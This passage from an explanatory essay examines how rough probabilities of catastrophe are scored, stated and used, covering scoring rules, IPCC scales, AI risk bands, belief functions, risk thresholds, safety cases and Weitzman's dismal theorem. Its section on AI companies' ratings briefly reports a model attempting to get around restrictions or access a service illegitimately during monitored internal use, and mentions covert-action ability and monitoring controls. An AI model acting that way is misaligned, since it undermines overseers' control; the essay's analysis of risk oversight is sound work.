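| True chance | Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |

Suppose one forecaster says one in a million when the true probability is one in a thousand, and another says 60% when it is 50%. The Brier score penalizes the first error a ten-thousandth as much as the second. For a decision about a catastrophe, the first error is worse, because it understates the expected deaths a thousandfold. The logarithmic score is a great improvement, since it penalizes the first error between a quarter and a third as much as the second.

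Under either score, we still have to wait for outcomes. Suppose two forecasters compete on 100 independent questions, each about an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. One forecaster says 1 in 1,000 every time, and the other says one in a million. There is a 90% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster wins under both scores, even though her estimates are too low by a factor of 1,000. The contest would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance that at least one event happens.

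When an event does happen, the logarithmic score heavily penalizes forecasters who gave it a low probability. A forecaster who said one in a million gets a penalty of 13.8, while one who said one in a thousand gets 6.9. That difference outweighs the lead the first forecaster would gain over nearly 7,000 questions on which nothing happened, so one surprise can decide a whole contest. Anyone who said zero gets an infinite penalty, which is fair but makes the scores hard to average.

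This also helps explain why the simple rules did well in FRI's tournament. The institute notes that many of its questions were about improbable events that did not happen, and a rule that always forecasts no change gets those right.

### Scoring something else instead

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes tournaments that still hold forecasters accountable for their short-term accuracy, but also use other methods. One option is to score forecasts of precursors, which are less harmful events that would probably come before the catastrophe. If a precursor has a 10% chance of occurring in each trial, about 30 trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The METR question is about such a precursor. Scoring it tests a forecaster's judgement about what AI systems will be able to do, but not about whether that ability would lead to the end of humanity. If the sceptics and the concerned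 agree about the precursor and disagree about the remaining step, even perfect forecasts of the precursor will not show which group is right about that step.

Researchers can also test people's estimates on rare events whose frequency is known. Karger gives deaths from lightning and falling fridges as examples, and says that in an early experiment with a few hundred people, some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. Such tests could show which answer format to use for small probabilities, but not who understands extinction. Answers can also depend on the examples shown. In FRI's follow-up to its survey of the public, when researchers removed the least probable examples from the list, several participants picked the lowest one left.

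Coherence is easier to check because it doesn't require knowing the outcomes. An expert who gives extinction by 2050 a higher probability than extinction by 2100 has made a mistake whatever happens. But Wright and colleagues found no significant correlation between how coherent people's forecasts were and how well calibrated they were. They compare coherence to the reliability of a metre rule that is 99 centimetres long, which gives the same wrong length every time. Multiplying coherent estimates can also magnify a shared bias. If an expert puts each of six steps in a chain at 80% of its correct probability, the result will be about a quarter (0.8⁶) of what it should be.

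The last substitute is to ask forecasters to predict one another's answers, which researchers can score as soon as everyone has replied. FRI paid bonuses for this in the tournament. The participants who predicted others' answers best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source, while those most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated how worried the others were. People who are good at predicting others' answers tend to be more accurate about the near future, and forecasters who misjudge their colleagues' views may not have listened to them.

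But the method rewards participants for knowing the prevailing opinion, and it gives no credit to someone who is right when the others are wrong. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the result that AI systems achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. A participant who predicted the superforecasters' figure exactly would have earned a bonus, regardless of how likely she thought the result was.

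## How should a rough judgement be stated?

Nobody can yet score a probability of catastrophe against what happens, so its users depend on how clearly the assessor states it. Suppose an assessor has judged the chance that, within a year, criminals will use an AI system to attack a power grid and kill at least 700 people. She could report the same invented judgement in five ways:

| Form | Statement | What the reader learns | What stays hidden |
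|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 1 in 2,000 | A figure to calculate with | How much evidence there is |
| Interval | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | How unsure the assessor is | Which part of the range she favours |
| Order-of-magnitude band | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | The rough size of the risk | Whether she doubts that this is the right band |
| Verbal term | "Exceptionally unlikely" | A general impression | The size of the risk |
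| Likelihood with confidence | "Exceptionally unlikely (low confidence)" | That the evidence is weak | How high the risk is if she is wrong |

### Numbers and ranges

A single number is easy to multiply, update and score, but a reader can't tell whether it comes from a thousand cases or a guess. The reader may also not know whether it is a median or a mean. If an assessor thinks every order of magnitude between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 is equally likely to contain the right figure, her median is about 1 in 3,200. Her mean, which is the figure needed to calculate expected deaths, is about 1 in 700 because the high values contribute most to it.

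An analyst can show her doubt about a probability by giving an interval, provided that she explains what its ends mean. They could be the lowest and highest answers from a panel, the ends of a range in which she has 90% confidence, or the lowest and highest values she thinks the evidence allows.

Some assessors give a range without favouring any number within it. In the theory of imprecise probabilities, the lower and upper values together are the whole judgement, as in the survey on climate tipping points by Kriegler and colleagues. Kutej and Rass found in their literature review that ordinary probabilistic methods are still the most common in risk management. They treat imprecise probabilities as a complement to these methods when knowledge is very poor.

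A wide interval can stay wide when evidence arrives. Suppose a new finding is ten times as likely if the grid attack is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the lower end rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the upper end from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11. The upper end is still about 900 times the lower end. The interval should stay this wide because the finding doesn't help settle which starting point was right.

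### Words for likelihood and confidence

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave the authors of the IPCC's climate reports a scale that ties words to probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
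| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". A Canadian climate report uses the same scale, and changingclimate.ca's *Figure-1.2* describes the boundaries between its categories as fuzzy.

The scale isn't fine enough for tail risks. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion. For a disaster that would kill a billion people, the first probability implies 5 million expected deaths and the second implies one.

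Without an agreed scale, people disagree widely about what probability words such as "likely" mean. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked people to put numbers on such phrases. "Likely" averaged 72%, with answers from 25% to 99%, and "unlikely" averaged 18%, with answers from 1% to 45%.

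*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports how more than 10,000 people in 24 countries understood the IPCC's terms for probability. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too high for improbable outcomes and too low for probable ones. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their estimates closer to the official meanings, so an author who uses a word should print the number too.

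The IPCC's second scale is for confidence. It runs from very low to very high, with no probabilities attached. In the IPCC's *Technical Summary*, confidence in a finding depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far it agrees. Practice was less uniform before the 2010 guidance. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), one of the three working groups had mostly used likelihood, another had combined likelihood with confidence, and the third had used a qualitative approach. *Unleashing expert judgment in assessment* (Mach, Mastrandrea and colleagues, 2017) found that after the guidance, author teams still related the two scales in different ways, often without explaining how.

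The pairing is especially hard to interpret when the probability is small. Suppose a report calls a disaster "exceptionally unlikely" with medium confidence. One reader takes this to mean a 70% chance that the analysis is right and the probability is about 0.5%, and a 30% chance that it is wrong and the probability is about 10%. The overall probability is then

0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.35%

That probability is too high to count as "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's own scale. Those who wrote the report know better than its readers what would follow if the analysis were wrong, so they should do this calculation themselves.

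### How scientists colour the burning embers

The IPCC also expresses risk in colour. Its burning-embers diagram has a vertical bar for each kind of risk. Global temperature rises from the bottom of the bar to the top, and the colour changes as the risk grows. *Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, traces the diagram back to the IPCC's 2001 report. The diagram's five bars, called "reasons for concern", cover threatened systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total worldwide damage, and large single events such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

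The designers used white, yellow and red, and avoided green because it might suggest safety. The 2014 report added purple and defined the colours more precisely. White now meant that scientists could not detect an effect and attribute it to climate change. Yellow meant moderate risk, red high risk, and purple very high risk, including irreversible harm and limits to people's ability to adapt.

A minister can see from a colour-coded chart of climate risk how much warming makes a risk high, but can't work out a probability from the colour, because it also reflects how severe and reversible the harm is. A likely but moderate harm and an unlikely but severe one could both be red.

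At first the authors placed the colour changes by discussing the literature at meetings, and they kept no systematic record. Some people working on the 2007 report objected that this relied too much on expert judgement. That report's chapter on the reasons for concern did not include an updated diagram, but one later appeared in a journal.

The 2019 report on land used a more formal procedure. Eight of its authors built a database from more than 300 articles and agreed on thresholds for each level of risk. For example, a risk counted as moderate if it was likely to affect fewer than a million people or between 50 and 300 million hectares. The experts then combined the Delphi and Sheffield methods to agree on the temperature at which each colour change occurs.

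The land report's experts also had to agree on how wide to make each colour change and how much confidence to claim for it. Suppose an expert thinks a risk probably becomes high at about 2 °C. She could report a change between 1.9 and 2.1 °C with low confidence, or between 1.5 and 2.5 °C with high confidence. Both describe the same belief, though the first looks more precise. The report's experts looked for the narrowest band that still kept confidence as high as possible.

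The 2019 report on oceans used scores instead, without a formal elicitation. It scored four kinds of low-lying coast, such as large cities and coral islands, on the hazards from rising seas and on how exposed and vulnerable their people and ecosystems were. It then subtracted points for responses such as sea walls and relocation, and converted the totals, which could range from 0 to 75, into colours. A critic can inspect each score, but a total has no meaning outside the scoring system.

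Between 2001 and 2018, the estimated warming at which the risk from large single events becomes high fell from about 5.5 °C to below 2 °C. Zommers and colleagues attribute this to new findings, such as evidence of past ice loss. Other shifts may come partly from changes in the definitions. The 2014 report placed the risks from extreme weather at slightly higher temperatures than the previous report, probably in part because a yellow rating now required scientists to attribute the harm to climate change.

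### Severity and likelihood bands for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use bands because an exact probability for something unprecedented would be falsely precise. Their framework adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors describe a path from a feature of an AI system to a harm in society, then choose a severity level and a likelihood level for the outcome within a stated period.

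| Severity level | Deaths | An example from the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 or more | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A third world war |

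The severity levels also have equivalents in money, lost jobs, environmental damage and social disorder. Likelihood level 8 means a chance of at least 1 in 10, and each level below it is ten times less likely, down to level 1, which starts at 1 in 100 million. Level 0 is for chances below 1 in a trillion. A grid converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. This is the part that the power-grid scenario needs:

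| Likelihood level | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 (1 in a million to 1 in 100,000) | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that criminals use the AI system against a power grid this year, a 1 in 20 chance that they then gain control of it, and a 1 in 20 chance that the resulting blackout kills at least 700 people. Multiplying these gives 1 in 2,000, which is likelihood level 5. With severity level 3, the risk level is 4.

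The assessor should also consider worse outcomes. If a blackout that kills 700 people has a 1 in 20 chance of growing into one that kills 40,000, the probability of the larger disaster is 1 in 40,000, and the risk level is again 4. If that disaster has a 1 in 10 chance of growing into one that kills 3.5 million, the probability is 1 in 400,000 and the risk level is 5. The framework's report card shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so the least likely of these three outcomes determines the result.

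Bands widen quickly when an assessor multiplies them. If she had recorded only a band for each of the first three steps, the product of those bands could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. That range covers three likelihood levels, so the risk level could be 3, 4 or 5. She should multiply her best numbers first and choose a band at the end.

Taking the maximum also hides how risks add up. Ten separate scenarios at 1 in 2,000 each give about a 1 in 200 chance that at least one happens. That is one likelihood level higher, but the report card would look the same as for a single scenario.

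Some details of the scale need correcting. No likelihood level covers chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so the one-in-a-billion risk from a particle collider has no level. For a disaster that kills everyone, rounding up to level 1 gives a risk level of 6, while rounding down to level 0 gives 0. The examples meant to help assessors judge likelihood also put two poker hands, a straight flush and four of a kind, in each other's bands.

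Teams discuss their disagreements and then keep the highest estimate that remains, to avoid understating the risk. The result is therefore a cautious figure, not a best guess. Expert reviewers liked how the framework breaks scenarios into steps, but asked for exercises to calibrate the assessors. Their approval doesn't show that assessors will choose the right bands.

### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

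Lohn thinks a single probability mixes up three things: evidence that a catastrophe will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but to add two questions: how certain are you that it will happen, and how certain are you that it won't? The answers form a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty in catastrophe, N is certainty in no catastrophe, and I is the ignorance left over. The three add up to 1. As with the partly seen die, Belief is C, and Plausibility is everything not ruled out:

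Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Lohn applies this to the 25% that the median concerned participant gave in FRI's adversarial collaboration. The figure could stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], from an expert who claims no ignorance and finds catastrophe 25% plausible. It could also stand for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from an expert who has almost no evidence either way and finds catastrophe 99.7% plausible.

Lohn's formula for turning certainties into a probability, C ÷ (C + N), gives 25% for both triplets. It fails when all the evidence is on one side. An expert with modest evidence for catastrophe and none against it, [0.25, 0, 0.75], would get a probability of 100%.

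An analyst can also adjust a triplet for the expert's reliability. Suppose an expert gives [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the analyst thinks she is only 30% reliable. Multiplying both certainties by 0.3 and assigning the rest to ignorance gives

[0.2 × 0.3, 0.8 × 0.3, 1 − 0.3] = [0.06, 0.24, 0.70]

If a 20% estimate is treated as 30% reliable, Belief falls to 6% and Plausibility rises to 76%. An ordinary probability can't move in both directions at once, but the 30% used to calculate this range is itself a judgement.

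### Two witnesses who disagree

Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources. Lohn illustrates the problem with characters from the board game Cluedo. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If only one person is guilty, both witnesses can't be reliable. The other three cases are possible:

| Case | Calculation | Weight | After Dempster's rule |
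|---|---|---|---|
| Only Peacock is reliable, so Mustard did it | 0.8 × 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| Only Scarlett is reliable, so Plum did it | 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Neither is reliable, so nobody knows | 0.2 × 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The impossible case has a weight of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other weights by the remaining 0.4. Belief in Mustard's guilt is then 50%, and its Plausibility is 62.5%. Yager's rule instead counts the 0.6 as ignorance, which leaves 0.20 for Mustard, 0.15 for Plum and 0.65 for ignorance.

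Strong conflict can make Dempster's rule give absurd results. Lotfi Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, imagined two doctors examining a patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a brain tumour 1%. Each has completely ruled out the other's main diagnosis, so the tumour is the only possibility left. Its weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, the conflict is 0.9999, and the rule gives

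0.0001 ÷ (1 − 0.9999) = 1

The doctors agreed that a tumour was very unlikely, but their combined Belief in it is 100%.

A defender of the rule can blame the inputs, because neither doctor should have ruled out the other's diagnosis completely. If the analyst treats each doctor as 90% reliable, Belief in the tumour falls from 100% to about 1%, and meningitis and concussion get about 47% each. This is a good defence, but such a large change after a modest discount makes the rule risky to use on experts who disagree as sharply as those on AI.

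Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining judgements can give strange and varied results. In another of his examples, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, the experts' combined Belief is 32%. If he treats them as certainty that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%. An analyst who has only the 15% and the 20% can't know which treatment is right, so asking the experts how much of the remainder is ignorance matters more than the choice of rule. Both rules also assume independent evidence, but experts who have read the same articles don't provide it.

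Ordinary probabilities can handle this example without a separate number for ignorance. Suppose Cluedo's six suspects are equally likely to be guilty beforehand, and that an unreliable witness names one of them at random. Bayes' theorem then gives Mustard 52.1%, Plum 39.6% and each of the others 2.1%. Dempster's rule gives exactly the same results if its 0.125 of ignorance is shared equally among the six suspects. The Bayesian has to state an assumption about what happens when neither witness is reliable, and a critic can then dispute it.

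A Bayesian can also argue that a probability, given with its reasons, already shows how little the assessor knows. Suppose two assessors both put a risk at 25%. One has seen 1,000 comparable cases, of which 250 went badly. The other has a hunch that she thinks is worth as much as four cases, one of which went badly. After one more bad case, the first moves to 251/1,001, or 25.1%, and the second to 2/5, or 40%. Stating how far new evidence would move each estimate therefore conveys the difference between them without a triplet.

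The reply works when the reasons accompany the number, but a minister often receives only the 25%. Lohn's two questions are an easy way to find out whether an expert has evidence against a catastrophe or just lacks evidence for one. Lohn notes that Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, also considers it a rich language for describing evidence. The triplets therefore seem more useful for describing one expert's position than for combining several. Lohn concedes that asking for Belief instead of probability doesn't make the unknown easier to quantify.

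### "Very low" risk in AI companies' reports

AI companies' risk ratings show why words need a scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 rates the overall alignment risk "very low". Alignment risk is the risk that the model causes serious harm by acting against its developers' intentions. The card's summary gives no probability, time period or level of harm for the rating.

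Anthropic supported this judgement by comparing Opus 5 with another model, Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated as very low. It judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies, and that the model's ability to act covertly did not reduce confidence in the assessment. The conclusion depends on the earlier rating being right. Increases in risk that look small individually can also add up over a series of such comparisons. In a series of five models, if each one after the first carries 1.5 times the risk of the one before, the last carries about 5.1 times the risk of the first.

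Earlier in 2026, Anthropic published a risk report focused on Claude Opus 4.6 that rated the risk "very low but not negligible" and gave more direct reasons. Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence, and it also relied on monitoring and security controls. A critic can question each of these reasons but still can't tell whether "not negligible" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

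The wording of a rating has also stayed the same while the risk rose. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. *Claude Opus 5*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes a similar statement that Opus 5's risk was higher than that of models released before Mythos Preview. If "very low" meant anything below 1%, the risk could rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 200 without any change in the rating.

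Vague ratings can also affect what a company tests. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the company decided not to run some tests because of a comparison that didn't necessarily justify skipping them.

Anthropic is more precise about capabilities and behaviour. It defines one weapons threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It treats Opus 5 as having this capability but, because of its safeguards, calls the remaining catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible". When it monitored Opus 5's use inside the company, it found attempts to get around restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. Turning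 this measured frequency into a risk of catastrophe would require estimates of how often such attempts succeed and how much harm follows.

A company that considers an exact probability misleading could publish a range instead. It might write that the chance of the model causing at least 700 deaths within a year, through actions nobody intended, is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and that the least certain step is whether monitoring would catch an attempt in time. It could also state how many times riskier the model is than its predecessor. That ratio may be easier to judge than either risk alone, because many unknowns, such as how quickly people would respond to an incident, are the same for both models.

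## What can a decision-maker do with a rough probability?

A regulator who receives a probability still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Many industries settle this in advance with a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the British nuclear industry as an example. A plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. Between those limits, the operator must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

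### One in a billion per flight hour

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to each kind of failure separately. European guidance on the rule explains where it came from. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The rule-makers assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

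10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

Engineers can calculate this figure from the records of individual parts. Suppose an aircraft has three control channels and can fly on any one of them. If a channel has run for 30,000 hours without failing, the rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than about one in 10,000 hours. If the channels fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is at most about one in a trillion. That leaves nearly all of the allowance of one in a billion for causes that could disable all three at once.

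Because aircraft designs change slowly, engineers can check the total probability of catastrophe from system failures against flight records. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 30 million hours in a decade. If no system failure causes a catastrophe in that time, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 1 in 10 million per hour, which equals the limit for all 100 failures together. The record is also evidence about the next aircraft, because manufacturers keep most of what worked.

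AI developers have neither advantage. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates for an engineer to multiply, and a company may replace a model within months with one that can do things its predecessor couldn't. So if AI had a one-in-a-billion limit, nobody could show that a model met it.

### Proposed thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold depends on how much computation went into training. Computation is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of danger, so they would use this threshold only to pick out models that need a closer look. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for example by requiring that a model add no more than a stated number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a stated amount of damage.

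They recommend setting the risk threshold first, using it to work out the capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator decides a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Experts estimate that a model scoring 60% on a laboratory-skills test would add 0.08 points, and one scoring 80% would add 0.3. The company can then release the 60% model as it is, but before releasing the 80% model it needs safeguards that remove at least two thirds of the added risk. If the experts' figures could be three times too low, the 60% model might add 0.24 points, so it needs safeguards too.

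This procedure gives companies a reason for the capability threshold, which they otherwise tend to set without considering how likely the harm is. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the company then has a motive to produce a low estimate, and the methods are loose enough that it could usually do so without lying. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, until the estimates improve. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists setting risk criteria among the field's unsolved problems.

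Late in 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. OpenAI would base the limits on capability rather than the probability of harm, using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text) and other tests. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

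### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Its safety chapter commits signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify, using methods that are at least state of the art.

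Estimates under the Code "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". Its examples include a score such as "moderate" and a grid entry such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. A company may give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, but doesn't have to.

The requirements for acting on the estimate are more specific:

- The company must define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It may add risk estimates to the definition. (Other criteria are allowed for some risks that tiers don't suit.)
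- It must leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and consider how accurate similar assessments have been.
- It may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.
- It must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, and say under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold.

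The Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so each company describes and justifies its own. That is understandable when nobody could verify a number. Companies must also say what would overturn their justification, which gives a regulator something to check. But two companies' "unlikely" ratings may not be comparable.

### OpenAI's position on safety cases

In September 2026, after a series of incidents with its agents, OpenAI called for a safety check during training, before a model is released. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI wants this documentation required now, but treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety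 cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

OpenAI's guidelines for AI training safety rely on people's objections instead of a numerical limit. A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run.

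Suppose any one of three reviewers can stop a run, and each has a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous run and a 10% chance of stopping a safe one. If they judge independently, together they stop 94% of the dangerous runs (1 − 0.4³) and 27% of the safe ones (1 − 0.9³). If they all rely on the same document and miss the same flaw, they could stop as few as 60% of the dangerous runs.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to its next stage. Its September guidelines had covered only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently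 advanced system, partly because the guidelines work by listing risks. Showing that a list of hazards is complete is a long-standing problem.

### When a rough range is enough

Often a decision-maker doesn't need to know the probability, only which side of some figure it is on. Let p be the chance of an accident, L the loss it would cause, r the fraction of the risk that a precaution removes, and C the precaution's cost. If the aim is to keep expected cost down, the precaution is worth taking when

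p × r × L > C, so the break-even probability is C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose an AI company's advisers can say only that the chance of an accident costing $100 billion is between 0.1% and 10%. Better monitoring would cost $20 million and halve the chance. A six-month delay for more testing would also halve it, but would cost $1 billion.

| | Monitoring | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million | $1 billion |
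| Expected saving if the chance is 0.1% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected saving if the chance is 10% | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Break-even probability | 0.04% | 2% |

The monitoring is worth its cost at every probability in the range, so the company would gain nothing from narrowing the range first. The delay is worth its cost only above 2%, which is well inside the range, so a better estimate is worth paying for. If 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, the average is about 5% and the company should delay. But there is an even chance that the right figure is 0.1%, in which case the company would spend $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. A study that revealed the right figure would prevent that mistake, so it would be worth up to half of $950 million, or $475 million.

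The other inputs can have ranges too. If the monitoring removed only a tenth of the risk, its break-even probability would rise from 0.04% to 0.2%, and the advisers' range would no longer settle the decision. The decision may depend more on how well the precaution works than on the probability an analyst has spent months estimating.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In both decisions the loss was fixed at $100 billion. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman considered the case where nobody can say how large the loss might be. He argued that in some circumstances the worst outcomes dominate the expected cost, however improbable they are, and he called this result the dismal theorem. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, explains the theorem and defends the precautionary approach to climate policy that Weitzman drew from it.

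An extra dollar matters more to people who have lost nearly everything. Economists often assume that its value is c⁻ᵑ, where c is the share of consumption that people have left and η is how strongly they dislike risk. With η = 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost 90% of their consumption. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is the probability of each outcome times the value of a dollar in that outcome, summed over all outcomes.

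In this invented example, a thin tail and a fat tail start with the same probability. The contribution is the probability times the value of a dollar.

| Consumption left | Value of a dollar | Thin-tail probability | Contribution | Fat-tail probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6 |
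| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 in 81,000 | 12 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.0001 | 1 in 256,000 | 391 |

The contributions add up to about 0.11 with the thin tail. With the fat tail, each row contributes more than the one before and the sum grows without limit, so people should be willing to pay any amount today to protect that future.

Weitzman thought that fat tails come from ignorance. If a quantity follows a bell curve but we have to estimate the curve's width from limited data, our uncertainty about the quantity follows a different curve, Student's t, whose tails shrink more slowly. More data make extreme values less likely, but the tails still shrink more slowly than a bell curve's.

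The theorem needs three conditions:

- The probability of ever-larger losses must fall more slowly than exponentially, with losses measured on a logarithmic scale as in the table.
- The decision-maker's aversion to risk must stay constant in relative terms, so that the value of a dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- There must be no floor under the losses.

Critics reply that the conclusion is built into these conditions. Frank cites William Nordhaus's point that the infinity follows from how Weitzman defined a fat tail. Weitzman accepted that an unlimited willingness to pay is absurd, and suggested capping the loss at a "value of statistical civilization", like the value economists put on a life saved. But then the answer depends largely on the cap. In the table, the fat tail adds up to 0.7 if people can lose at most 99% of their consumption, and to about 404 if they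 can lose up to 99.99%. Weitzman doubted that anyone could justify a particular cap ethically.

A calculation that caps the possible loss can still change a policy. Frank reports that the economist Simon Dietz ran a standard climate model with uncertain inputs and a maximum loss of 99%. The average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide came to between $224 and $445, depending on the emissions path and the value placed on the future. The US government had got about $43 from the same model for one of those emissions paths, but it used a higher discount rate, so the comparison isn't exact.

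The estimated probability of extreme warming also needs checking. Wagner and Weitzman estimated in 2015 that greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million would bring an 11% chance of more than 6 °C of warming. At that concentration, 6 °C of warming requires a climate sensitivity of about 4.5 °C, and the 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues puts the chance of a higher sensitivity at about 7%. The newer figure is lower, but an adviser who left it out would be making a decision that belongs to the minister. Weitzman's case for considering such small chances still holds despite the criticism. His argument that the expected loss is infinite doesn't help anyone choose, because the same reasoning could justify unlimited spending on protection against asteroids, pandemics and AI.

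### Rules for a set of probabilities

If the company releases now, the expected cost is between $0.1 billion and $10 billion. If it delays, the expected cost is between $1.05 billion and $6 billion, including $1 billion for the delay. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for making such choices without settling on one probability.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
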